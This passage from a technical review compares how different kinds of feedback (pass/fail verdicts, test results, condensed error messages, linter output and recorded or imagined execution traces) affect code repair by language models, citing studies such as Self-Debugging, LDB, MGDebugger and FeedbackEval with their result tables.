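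Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling, the opposite of what Verma found. Part of the difference is probably that the repair loop could stop at the first success, while the resampling score required all five samples. Verma let both methods stop early. The 2026 loop also returned error messages and always used the model's most likely output, whereas resampling sampled randomly. Its results therefore can't show how a pass or fail verdict alone would affect the stronger models.

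The closest evidence on larger models comes from Adnan and Kuhn's LiveCodeBench experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and gave them only a verdict when a hidden test failed. Across 449 cases that an earlier loop had left unsolved, a new loop solved 11 with its first programs and another 11 with up to five repairs per case. Six fresh samples per case solved 29, but the difference between 29 and 22 was not statistically significant. Some repair attempts also received execution traces from visible tests, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of the verdict.

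Resampling may lose some of its advantage as models improve. Six fresh samples from the 7B model solved 26.2% of the BigCodeBench tasks that its loop had failed, but six from the 72B model solved only 15.9% of the tasks that its own loop had failed. The 72B model's remaining tasks were probably harder, but Adnan and Kuhn also suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program when asked again without feedback.

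## Adding error messages, failing inputs and expected outputs

A model that keeps writing the same wrong program may do better if the feedback shows how the program failed. Chen and colleagues made the first broad comparison of how much such details help when added to a verdict, running their Self-Debugging loop with Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder.

### Self-Debugging with each kind of feedback

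A turn of Self-Debugging has up to three steps. The model first generates a program, then explains it, either by describing the code in ordinary language or by writing out how it would run on a sample input. The last step is a feedback message about whether the program is correct, which comes from unit tests if there are any and otherwise from the model's own judgement. The model learns this routine from worked examples in the prompt, without extra training.

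The simplest version returns only a verdict, without an explanation. A second version adds the actual output or error message from the failed tests. Two more versions add either the model's explanation or its "trace" to these test results. The model writes this trace without running the code, so the scores are not evidence about recorded traces. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
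|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, no debugging | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| TransCoder, verdict | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
| TransCoder, test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 76.4 |
| TransCoder, test results and explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| TransCoder, test results and imagined trace | 87.9 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| MBPP, no debugging | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 47.2 |
| MBPP, verdict | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 50.6 |
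| MBPP, test results | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 52.2 |
| MBPP, test results and explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| MBPP, test results and imagined trace | 70.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 53.2 |

For GPT-4 on TransCoder, the verdict raised the score by 3.6 percentage points and the test results raised it by another 7.9. Adding an explanation to the test results gained a further 1.6 points, while adding an imagined trace instead gained 0.7. On MBPP, the verdict raised the score by 6.0 points and the test results by another 1.8. Adding an explanation then lowered it by 0.2 points and adding an imagined trace lowered it by 0.4, a difference of one or two problems out of 500.

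The 7.9-point gain is unusually large. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, adding test results to the verdict raised the score by 1.1 to 3.5 points. GPT-4 had more room to improve on TransCoder because 19.1% of the tasks remained unsolved with the verdict alone, but it also made better use of the test results, solving 41% of the remaining tasks, compared with 13% to 21% for the other models.

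The gain from the verdict includes the benefit of trying again, and the table has no resampling control to separate the two effects. The comparison between the verdict and test results is fairer because both loops had the same limit on turns. Explanations and imagined traces also make the model write more before each revision, so they add computation as well as any insight.

Both benchmarks put the visible tests in the task description, so even a model given only a verdict had the inputs and expected outputs. The test results added only what the program had actually done, so most of the benefit came from the model not having to work that out itself. This can help a great deal in translation. When GPT-3.5 repaired TransCoder programs, over 30% of its successful repairs dealt with differences between C++ and Python. For example, dividing two integers with `/` drops the remainder in C++ but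 gives a fractional result in Python, and an output of 3.5 where the test expects 3 makes the difference obvious. Since all ten TransCoder tests were visible, though, some of the gain could come from programs fitted to those tests.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the models without running the tests, so that each model had to judge its own program. GPT-4's best score fell from 90.4% to 78.4% on TransCoder, barely above its score with no debugging, and from 80.6% to 76.4% on MBPP. GPT-3.5 scored 89.1% on TransCoder with every kind of feedback, the same as with no debugging. On MBPP, Codex's score fell from 61.4% with no debugging to 57.6% when its only feedback was its own verdict on whether the program was correct. With an imagined execution trace, it scored 66.2%, so writing out the execution can help when the model has no test results. But when Codex had test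 results, adding an imagined trace lowered its TransCoder score by 3.7 points.

### Cleaning up an error message

Raw error messages can be long but contain little useful information. A traceback may include lines from the test harness and from libraries, and a function that keeps calling itself can fill it with repeated entries. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025) presents PyCapsule, a repair system that processes the error message before passing it to the model. Its error handler identifies the type of error, removes irrelevant parts of the traceback and shortens recursion errors, which could otherwise exceed the model's context length. It then rewrites the rest as a short message in plain language. The handler is a conventional program, so it needs no extra model call.

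For the earlier crash in `sum_even`, a condensed message might read:

```
TypeError on line 4: the code applies % to a list and an integer.
```

PyCapsule processes the error message to keep the error's type, location and cause, and drops the lines about the test file. It also leaves out earlier repair attempts, so the model receives only the task description, its latest program and the processed error.

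To measure the handler's contribution, Adnan and colleagues removed it and passed the raw output to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The success rate fell by 9% on HumanEval, 12% on MBPP and 4% on BigCodeBench. They attribute the smaller drop on BigCodeBench to its test format. HumanEval and MBPP use bare `assert` statements, which typically produced only the word `AssertionError` in their setup. BigCodeBench uses structured unit tests with descriptive names. With Python's standard test library, the raw output of such a test can show that `test_adds_even_numbers` failed with `4 != 6`, which already gives the test's purpose and both values.

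The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better wording from that of a shorter prompt, because removing the handler changed both the wording and the length. It also used the smallest model in the study, which Adnan and colleagues chose partly because a stronger one might succeed without the help.

A test can also show the model how to call the function. MBPP's descriptions often leave out the function's name and arguments. PyCapsule hides the tests from the model but takes a name and an example call from the first one. Without this step, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate on MBPP fell from 80.7% to 17.3%, because the tests called functions by names that the model had not used. In Self-Debugging, where the prompt included a test, Chen and colleagues found that reordering the arguments and matching their types could still fix over 10% of the initial MBPP programs. Some of the benefit of showing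 a failing test may therefore come from correcting the function's interface rather than its logic.

### Different feedback on the same broken programs

In a loop such as Self-Debugging, each kind of feedback leads to different revisions, so the later messages describe different programs. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *FeedbackEval* by giving five models the same broken programs and one attempt to repair each. Their 572 tasks came from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions from real projects) and SWE-bench Verified (real GitHub issues). From SWE-bench Verified, they kept 178 issues whose fix fitted inside one function. For HumanEval and CoderEval, they created faults with rule-based edits and GPT-4o-mini, or used incorrect programs that a model had written.

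Test feedback included failing inputs, expected outputs and error traces. Dai and colleagues' "compiler feedback" came from tools such as pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes and poor style without running it. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of comment, one without seeing the correct solution and one after reading it. Mixed feedback combined the verdict, test results, pylint messages and the second kind of comment. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired, averaged over the three sources.

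| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 52.4 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| Pylint messages | 47.7 | 51.6 | 56.0 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Test feedback | 55.8 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Comment without the solution | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Comment with the solution | 62.2 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Mixed | 61.8 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

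Every model scored higher with test feedback than with the verdict alone, by 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The number of attempts was the same, so extra tries can't explain the difference. Test feedback made the prompt longer, but so did pylint messages, and they lowered every model's average score. Scores with pylint messages were slightly higher than with the verdict alone on HumanEval but much lower on the SWE-bench tasks, where they averaged 34.9% against 43.5%. In one example, the program called a function with too many arguments. After seeing the traceback, the model removed the extra one. The pylint messages were about unused arguments instead, and the model's revision kept the original error.

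The comments written with the solution show how useful a correct diagnosis would be, but in a normal repair loop the reviewer has no reference program to read. Without one, GPT-4o-mini's comments were worse feedback than the verdict for every model. Adding the other layers of feedback to the informed comment raised the overall average only from 62.9% to 63.6%, and on the SWE-bench tasks this mixed feedback did slightly worse than the comment alone. Dai and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt diluted the important information.

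Dai and colleagues also ran the loop for three attempts, updating the feedback each time. With test feedback, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 68.2% of the SWE-bench programs on its first attempt and 75.7% by its third. With a verdict, it went from 59.4% to 65.7%. Repair rates rose more with test feedback than with the verdict in all 15 combinations of model and task source, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did slightly better with the verdict on HumanEval after three attempts. This is what one would expect if the new details matter, since test feedback describes each new failure while the verdict repeats the same sentence. But they ran the three-attempt experiment only once, and their newest model was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

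A replication shows how much such scores can vary. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) reran an earlier 394-task version with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the original programs and feedback messages. Test feedback again did best overall, scoring 2.9 points higher than the verdict for GPT-4o and 4.1 points higher for Claude. On HumanEval, however, GPT-4o repaired 78.7% with test feedback and 79.3% with the verdict, compared with 85.6% and 81.0% in the original study. The test-feedback score fell by 6.9 points, or about 11 of 164 programs, which is more than its original 4.6-point lead over the verdict.

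### More tests and more rounds

The tests in BigCodeBench describe failures in more detail. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used BigCodeBench tasks and allowed up to ten rounds of feedback. The feedback combined compiler messages with results from some or all of the tests, and with comments that GPT-4o wrote as a novice or an expert. The novice mainly put the compiler and test output into words, sometimes adding guesses. The expert compared the program with the correct solution. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within the ten rounds.

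| Model | First program | Compiler only | With some tests | With all tests | With all tests and novice comments | Compiler and expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 |

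Compiler messages alone made almost no difference because the programs rarely triggered any. Even the first programs from CodeLlama 7B, the weakest model in the study, all compiled.

Results from all the tests raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points but DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's by only 2.3. These gains include all the effects of test feedback, including the verdict and the chance to try again, because Han and colleagues had no condition that gave only a verdict. Using all the tests instead of some can also expose failures that the smaller set missed, so the model may get more useful attempts as well as more information. With all tests visible, the model was also graded on tests it had already seen.

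Novice comments raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 37.5% to 48.2% and GPT-4 by only two points. This fits the idea of usable information, because rewording test output makes it easier for a weak model to use. But GPT-4o, which wrote the comments, was stronger than DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and may have added some of its own diagnosis. The comments were also based on real test output, which may be why they helped here while unaided comments did harm in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

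After one round, GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the tasks with the expert comments and 97.9% with the reference program itself, so the comments did not simply give away the answer. Adding results from all the tests to compiler messages and expert comments lowered the share of tasks Qwen1.5 32B solved from 75.9% to 57.1%, but raised Qwen1.5 72B's from 84.4% to 87.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that several kinds of feedback at once can distract a smaller model.

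### Crashes and wrong answers

These averages combine crashes with wrong answers, and models can repair both. In Self-Debugging, 61.9% of GPT-3.5's successful repairs on TransCoder and 69.2% of GPT-4's on MBPP fixed wrong outputs, and the rest fixed runtime errors. These are shares of the successful repairs, so they don't show which kind of error was easier to fix. In most of the repaired wrong-output cases, the initial program was very close to a correct one.

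Lalonde and colleagues tested compilation errors and logic errors separately in Java. They had GPT-4o-mini insert one error of each kind into separate copies of 50 working programs and then try to repair them. Each cell shows how many of the 50 programs it repaired in one attempt.

| Fault | Verdict | Compiler or test output | GPT-4o-mini's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation error | 46 | 47 | 39 |
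| Logic error | 43 | 41 | 37 |

Neither compiler messages nor test output gave significantly different results from the verdict. Most of the compilation errors were syntax errors, which a model can usually find in the code without a message. The tests for logic errors used an assertion that checks whether a condition is true. Unless the programmer adds a message, the failure output shows only that the condition was false, not the values the test compared. The test output in this experiment was therefore close to a verdict, unlike the failing inputs and expected outputs in the Python study.

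The experiment was also small and probably easy, since GPT-4o-mini was repairing its own faults. For logic errors, the 95% confidence interval ran from 69% to 90% with test output and from 74% to 93% with the verdict, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect in either direction. Some repairs of logic errors introduced new compilation errors, so a loop meant to correct wrong answers still needs to report compilation errors.

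## How execution traces are recorded, shortened and shown to a model

The details of a test failure include the value the program returned but not the steps that led to it. To supply those steps, a repair system runs the program again on the failing input and records its state along the way. It then has to shorten the record and arrange it in the prompt, and the way it does either can hide the fault from the model.

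### Recording a run

In Python, a repair system can record a trace by passing a tracing function to `sys.settrace`. The interpreter calls this function whenever the program enters or returns from a function, reaches a new line, or raises an exception. At each call, the tracing function can read the current line number and the local variables. The call for a line comes just before that line runs, so the system can identify what the line changed by comparing the variables at that call with those at the next.

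The hook misses some events. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *NExT* that their tracer can't follow code written in C, such as parts of the numerical library numpy, and doesn't record whether an `if` condition was true, so a reader has to infer that from which line ran next. Steps can also be missing from a trace when a program does several of them in one line. If `sum_even` were the single line `return sum(x for x in numbers if x % 2 == 1)`, a log of its variables would contain only the list and the wrong total.

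PySnooper, an open-source library, saves programmers from writing a recorder themselves. They add one line above a function, and the library logs each line that runs and each variable that changes. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, used it for the Python programs they gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after removing timestamps and terminal formatting codes. For the faulty `sum_even`, a log in that format begins:

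```
Starting var:.. numbers = [1, 2, 3, 4]
call     1  def sum_even(numbers):
line     2      total = 0
New var:....... total = 0
line     3      for x in numbers:
New var:....... x = 1
line     4          if x % 2 == 1:
line     5              total += x
Modified var:.. total = 1
```

The full log has 24 lines for a six-line function, but a much shorter one is sometimes enough. In an example from Haque and colleagues, a search function should have returned 6 but returned `None`. Its log shows that the function set an index, defined an inner function, `helper`, and returned without calling it.

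Print statements need no tracing hook and work in almost any language. However, a person or a model has to decide where to put them, and changing them means running the program again.

### Cutting the record to fit the prompt

Haque and colleagues found traces with more than 10,000 entries in all three of their datasets, and an infinite loop would produce entries forever. They truncated any prompt longer than 200 lines, which affected 5% of the trace prompts in one dataset and almost 10% in another. Cutting the end of a log removes the last steps before the function returned, which may include the steps that went wrong.

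Adnan and Kuhn instead remove values from the middle, keeping the first four and the last two when a variable takes more than six. They also clip any value longer than 40 characters and limit the whole trace to 6,000 characters. This works well for `sum_even`, which makes the same mistake on every pass through the loop. But if a function mishandles only negative numbers, and the seventh of ten inputs is the only negative one, the shortened trace would leave out the pass that went wrong.

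A recorder can shorten a trace without losing information by logging only the variables that changed. Ni and colleagues did this, shortened loops and wrote the values as comments in the code. With all three tests traced, 95% of their repair tasks fitted into 2,048 tokens, compared with 60% in an older format that wrote out each executed line with its variables.

### Different layouts for the same run

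Adnan and Kuhn also write values on the lines that produced them. In their style, the failing run of `sum_even` becomes:

```
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0            # total: 0
    for x in numbers:    # x: 1, 2, 3, 4
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x   # total: 1, 4
    return total
```

The comments add no lines to the program, but they don't directly show which values occurred together. The reader has to work out that the totals 1 and 4 belong with x = 1 and x = 3. Ni and colleagues avoid this by numbering each state in the order of execution.

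LDB, the debugger that Zhong and colleagues built, groups the run by basic block and repeats the code of a block each time it runs. Part of the same run would look like this:

```
[BLOCK-1]
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=0 x=1
            total += x
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=1 x=1
[BLOCK-2]
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=1 x=1
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 1:
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=1 x=2
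[BLOCK-3]
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=1 x=2
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 1:
    # numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4] total=1 x=3
```

In block 3, x goes from 2 to 3 while the total stays at 1, so the program has passed over an even number.

A model can also read the log and write a shorter version. Haque and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and compared the result with the original log, inline comments and an imagined trace. The broken programs came from Refactory (student exercises in Python), HumanEval-Java (HumanEval problems in Java with inserted bugs) and RunBugRun (Python contest submissions). Each prompt contained one failing test, and the model made one repair attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed every test.

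| Model and dataset | Imagined trace | Separate log | Inline comments | Log condensed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Refactory | 42.1 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval-Java | 33.1 | 33.4 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RunBugRun | 27.0 | 44.5 | 38.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4, Refactory | 71.5 | 73.7 | 65.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval-Java | 49.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4, RunBugRun | 60.2 | 55.8 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

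The condensed log beat the separate log in five of the six rows. For GPT-3.5, though, a stronger model had summarized the trace, and the summary may have included part of the diagnosis.

Inline comments did worse than a separate log in four rows. Haque and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such comments in training, and that a long history inside a loop pushes the rest of the program further away. Because the code and the trace were mixed, the 200-line limit could also remove part of the program. Haque and colleagues wrote every event in a loop on a new line, so these problems are less likely in the compact formats of Adnan and Kuhn or Ni and colleagues. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against inline comments in general.

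### LDB and its judgement on each block

Zhong and colleagues modelled LDB on how programmers pause a program at breakpoints and check whether its variables have the intended values. When a program fails a visible test, LDB goes through three stages.

LDB first profiles the program by dividing it into basic blocks and building a control flow graph, which shows which blocks can run after which. It then runs the failing test and records the path taken, B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ. Each step of the path is a triple (Vᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ, Vᵢ), where Vᵢ contains the values of all the variables used so far, taken after the i-th block runs.

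In the debugging stage, the model receives these steps with the task description and the failed test. For each block, it judges whether the code is correct and explains why. In the regeneration stage, the model uses its judgements and explanations to write a new program, which goes back through the repair loop.

To shorten the prompt, LDB includes only the first five and last five blocks when the path has more than ten. The run of `sum_even` on [1, 2, 3, 4] has seven blocks, so LDB would include them all. A run on the numbers from 1 to 10 would have 16, so LDB would drop the middle six.

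LDB also asks about all the selected blocks at once. If it asked about them one at a time in the same conversation, each question would include all the earlier ones. With B blocks of N tokens each, the total would be:

N(1 + 2 + … + B) = N·B(B + 1)/2

Ten blocks of 100 tokens would therefore use 5,500 input tokens, compared with 1,000 in a single batch.

In one example, a function had to check that a list was in ascending order and contained no number more than twice. It returned `False` for [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4], which meets both conditions. GPT-3.5 judged the first five blocks correct and found the mistake in the last one, which rejected any number that appeared more than once. That block computed the count inside a single expression, so the trace's variable values before and after the block did not include it. The trace helped by showing that the loop had finished normally, but the model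 still had to find the wrong condition by reading the code.

### What LDB gained over explanations and imagined traces

Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with the two versions of Self-Debugging in which the model explains its program or imagines a trace. They rebuilt both from the published description because the code was not available. All the methods started with the same programs and used the same tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

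| Model and benchmark | No debugging | Explanation | Imagined trace | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 73.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 82.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 49.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B, TransCoder | 69.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B, MBPP | 51.2 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
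| StarCoder, HumanEval | 39.0 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| StarCoder, TransCoder | 61.8 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| StarCoder, MBPP | 51.6 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.4 |

With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, LDB solved 15 more of the 164 problems than no debugging did, a gain of 9.1 points. Using the explanation alone solved 12 more, so LDB's lead over it was three problems. The largest gain in the table, 9.8 points for CodeLlama on TransCoder, shrinks to 0.2 points when compared with the explanation alone. LDB came first in all nine rows, which would be surprising if the recorded values had no effect, but its lead over the better alternative was never more than 1.8 points.

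LDB had a larger lead over Self-Debugging when GPT-3.5 debugged HumanEval programs from Reflexion, a stronger code-writing system. LDB raised the score from 91.5% to 95.1%, while Self-Debugging reached 92.1%, or five fewer problems.

On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, both versions of Self-Debugging and resampling gained almost nothing after two or three turns. LDB improved more slowly at first but kept solving new problems, reaching 84.1% after 20 turns. Recording the run added only 0.09 seconds to a turn of about 17 seconds. Two calls to the model took most of that time.

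Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check whether LDB had correctly identified the faulty block. GPT-4 rated LDB's choice correct in 94% of the HumanEval cases and 87% of the TransCoder cases. These figures probably overstate how often LDB finds a fault, because they cover only programs that LDB had repaired and GPT-4 was given the final version.

Later results were much less favourable to LDB. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own system, MGDebugger, in *From Code to Correctness*, using three open models with 7 to 22 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

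| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeQwen1.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 76.8 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| Verdict | 82.3 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Explanation | 87.2 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| Imagined trace | 86.0 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| LDB, by line | 82.3 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| LDB, by block | 84.1 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| LDB, by function | 81.7 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| MGDebugger | 94.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |

LDB by block did worse than the explanation with every model, and worse than the bare verdict with two of them. On MBPP, it beat the explanation only with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Shi and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they may have tuned LDB less carefully than their own method. But the explanation was also a competing baseline, and it did well. LDB's small lead in the original experiments may therefore depend on the models or the implementation.

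### Lines, blocks or whole functions

Zhong and colleagues chose basic blocks after testing other units. The line version recorded variables around every line and kept up to 50 lines, while the function version recorded them only at the start and end of the function. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved, the average number of turns and, for CodeLlama, the average number of tokens used per problem.

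| Unit | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-3.5 turns | CodeLlama solved | CodeLlama turns | CodeLlama tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 80.5 | 6.4 | 53.7 | 9.1 | 72,000 |
| Block | 82.9 | 6.2 | 55.5 | 7.8 | 52,000 |
| Function | 79.9 | 8.1 | 53.7 | 9.3 | 54,000 |

Blocks also used the fewest tokens with GPT-3.5, and functions used the most because they needed more turns. Zhong and colleagues argue that a single line is often too small to have a purpose that the model can check against the task description. For example, `total += x` looks fine unless the reader also sees the condition that led to it. A whole function has a clear purpose, but its start and end values add little to the failure detail.

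The explanation seems reasonable, though the differences are small. GPT-3.5 solved four more problems with blocks than with lines, and five more than with functions. With either lines or functions, it scored below the 81.1% it reached by explaining its code without any recorded values. When Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on HumanEval, blocks were clearly best for only one of the three models, tied with lines for another and came last for the third, CodeQwen1.5.

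The run of a short function may not need to be divided. Adnan and Kuhn put the whole annotated program in the prompt and don't ask for a judgement on each part, but they expect longer programs may need summaries by block.

### Print debugging

A system can have the model choose what to record, instead of recording everything and cutting it down. In *Leveraging Print Debugging to Improve Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Hu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 add print statements to its failed program without changing the rest. They ran the new version on the failing test and gave GPT-4 the output. GPT-4 then explained step by step how the expected answer follows from the input, explained the log line by line, and looked for the first disagreement between the two explanations.

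The worked example in their prompt is a function that should round each number up before squaring it. The log for [1.4, 4.2, 0] begins:

```
num: 1.4, rounded_num: 1
sum_of_squares: 1
```

The explanation of the test says that 1.4 should become 2, so the first line of the log already contradicts it.

GPT-4 added 2.5 print statements per round on average. Most logs had fewer than 20 lines, but about 17% of rounds produced a log that exceeded the length limit, often because a print statement was inside an infinite loop.

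Hu and colleagues tested print debugging on problems from the programming site LeetCode. Of the 39 medium problems, GPT-4 solved 6 without debugging, 8 with a verdict, 10 with details of the failure, 9 when it also explained its code, and 16 with print debugging. Print debugging solved only two more of the 132 easy problems than explanation did. Every method solved 2 of the 40 hard problems, because GPT-4 usually misunderstood the task or chose the wrong algorithm.

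The log accounted for only part of the gain on the medium problems. GPT-4 solved 14 both when it explained the test without seeing a log and when it explained only the log. Adding the log to the explained test let it solve two more, whereas working through the expected answer had let it solve four more than failure detail alone. With 39 problems and one run, neither difference is reliable.

In one of the examples, GPT-4 misread the log. The task was to count the letters left over after splitting a string into dictionary words. The log ended with the correct count, 1, followed by a return value of 0, because the last line of the program needlessly subtracted 1. GPT-4 noticed that the return value was wrong but blamed a line inside the loop. It added an expression to that line that always equaled zero, so the program behaved as before. GPT-4 needed three rounds to pass the tests.

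### Letting the model imagine the trace

MGDebugger runs tests but has the model simulate the execution trace instead of recording it. The model first splits the program into small functions that call one another, then derives tests for each function from the visible tests of the whole program. MGDebugger runs these tests, starting with the functions that call no others. When a function fails a test, the model acts as a Python interpreter, writes out how the important variables change, and repairs the function before MGDebugger moves up to the next.

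Shi and colleagues give several reasons for having the model imagine the trace. The model can skip variables that don't matter, including those inside functions that have already passed their tests, and it can relate each step to what the code is meant to do. They add that some programs need hardware or libraries that are hard to set up, but this advantage is limited in MGDebugger because it has to run the small functions to test them anyway.

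To see whether real values would help, they replaced the imagined traces with recorded ones from LDB, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

| Version of MGDebugger | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined trace | 94.5 | 80.0 |
| Recorded trace | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| No imagined trace | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Imagined trace, program not split up | 89.0 | 78.2 |

The imagined trace did best, by three problems on HumanEval and five on MBPP. Shi and colleagues also report that recorded traces lowered the share of broken HumanEval programs repaired from 76.3% to 47.4%, but the second figure can't be right if the overall score of 92.7% is correct. That score means MGDebugger repaired 26 of the 38 broken programs, or 68%. Splitting up the program mattered more than either kind of trace. MGDebugger's large lead over the other methods may also come partly from extra computation, since each of its turns includes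 separate model calls for every small function.

A trace that the model predicts may be wrong. Shi and colleagues checked 413 predicted values in 38 HumanEval programs and found that 389 (94%) were correct. Nine of the 38 repairs had failed, and correcting the wrong values by hand made two of them succeed.

Complete traces are much harder to predict. When Haque and colleagues had GPT-4 predict them, its traces exactly matched the recorded ones for 50% of the working student programs, 26% of the failing ones and 15% of programs from a more varied collection. Most errors were missing or extra changes to variables, especially in loops. GPT-4 sometimes corrected the code while tracing it, so an exception in the real run was missing from the predicted trace.

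That kind of mistake is particularly harmful in repair, because the trace then describes a program that works. In the comparison by Haque and colleagues, a recorded log beat an imagined trace in five of six cases, although GPT-4 did better with the imagined one on RunBugRun. MGDebugger reduces the risk by giving the model short functions to simulate and a failed test to explain. If the model's trace ends with the expected output, the failed test shows that the trace is wrong, but a trace that ends with the program's actual wrong output can still contain mistakes in earlier steps.

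## Whether traces improve repair beyond the error message

Recording a trace is worthwhile only if it leads to repairs that the model would not have made from the failure details alone. The tests of LDB and MGDebugger don't settle this, because both systems also changed how the model worked through its program. Comparisons that come closer to isolating the effect of traces give mixed results. GPT-4 did slightly better with traces on two collections of bugs and worse on a third. Two Llama 3.1 models did no better with traces on contest problems. Four Qwen2.5 models solved clearly more tasks with traces than by resampling, but only on one of three benchmarks.

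### The same bugs with and without a trace

Haque and colleagues also compared their trace prompts with an error prompt, which contained only the program, one failing test and the failure message. The model wrote one repair for each failing test of each program. The table shows the percentage of correct repairs, including the results for the separate log and for GPT-4's condensed version.

| Model and dataset | Repairs attempted | Error prompt | Trace prompt | Condensed trace |
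|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Refactory | 579 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval-Java | 634 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RunBugRun | 559 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4, Refactory | 579 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval-Java | 634 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4, RunBugRun | 559 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 57.0 |

The full trace helped in two of the six settings, both with GPT-4. Compared with no trace, GPT-4 made 11 more correct repairs on HumanEval-Java and 16 more on RunBugRun but 31 fewer on Refactory, or four fewer overall. GPT-3.5 made 49 fewer across the three datasets.

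The results are similar if we count programs with at least one correct repair. On HumanEval-Java, the trace raised GPT-4's count from 104 to 112 of 157 programs. On RunBugRun the count rose by only two, out of 456 programs, and on Refactory it fell by nine, out of 138.

Haque and colleagues could not explain the loss on Refactory. Its runs had a median of one variable change, compared with five on RunBugRun, so a trace may have provided little extra information. That would explain a lack of improvement but not the loss of 31 repairs. Truncation affected only about 5% of the Refactory trace prompts, or roughly 29, so it probably explains only part of the loss.

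GPT-4 scored 60.2% on RunBugRun when prompted to imagine the execution trace, higher than with either of the other two prompts. The imagined-trace prompt told it to follow the run and work out the fix before writing any code, so the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the predicted values.

### Whether long traces do the damage

Haque and colleagues suspected that long traces confuse the model. On HumanEval-Java and RunBugRun, the median trace was longer and had more variable changes for failed repairs than for correct ones, but on Refactory, failed repairs had shorter traces.

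These medians are weak evidence, because a long trace often comes from a complicated program, which would be harder to repair with any feedback. Haque and colleagues ran a better test by giving the model the trace only when it was shorter than a limit, and the error prompt otherwise. They tried limits from 25 to 50 and reported the best result. If long traces were hurting repair, this mixture should have beaten always including the trace. It did so in only two of the six settings, and it did not beat the error prompt alone in either of them. With GPT-4 on HumanEval-Java, it lowered the score from 51.1% to 49.2%.

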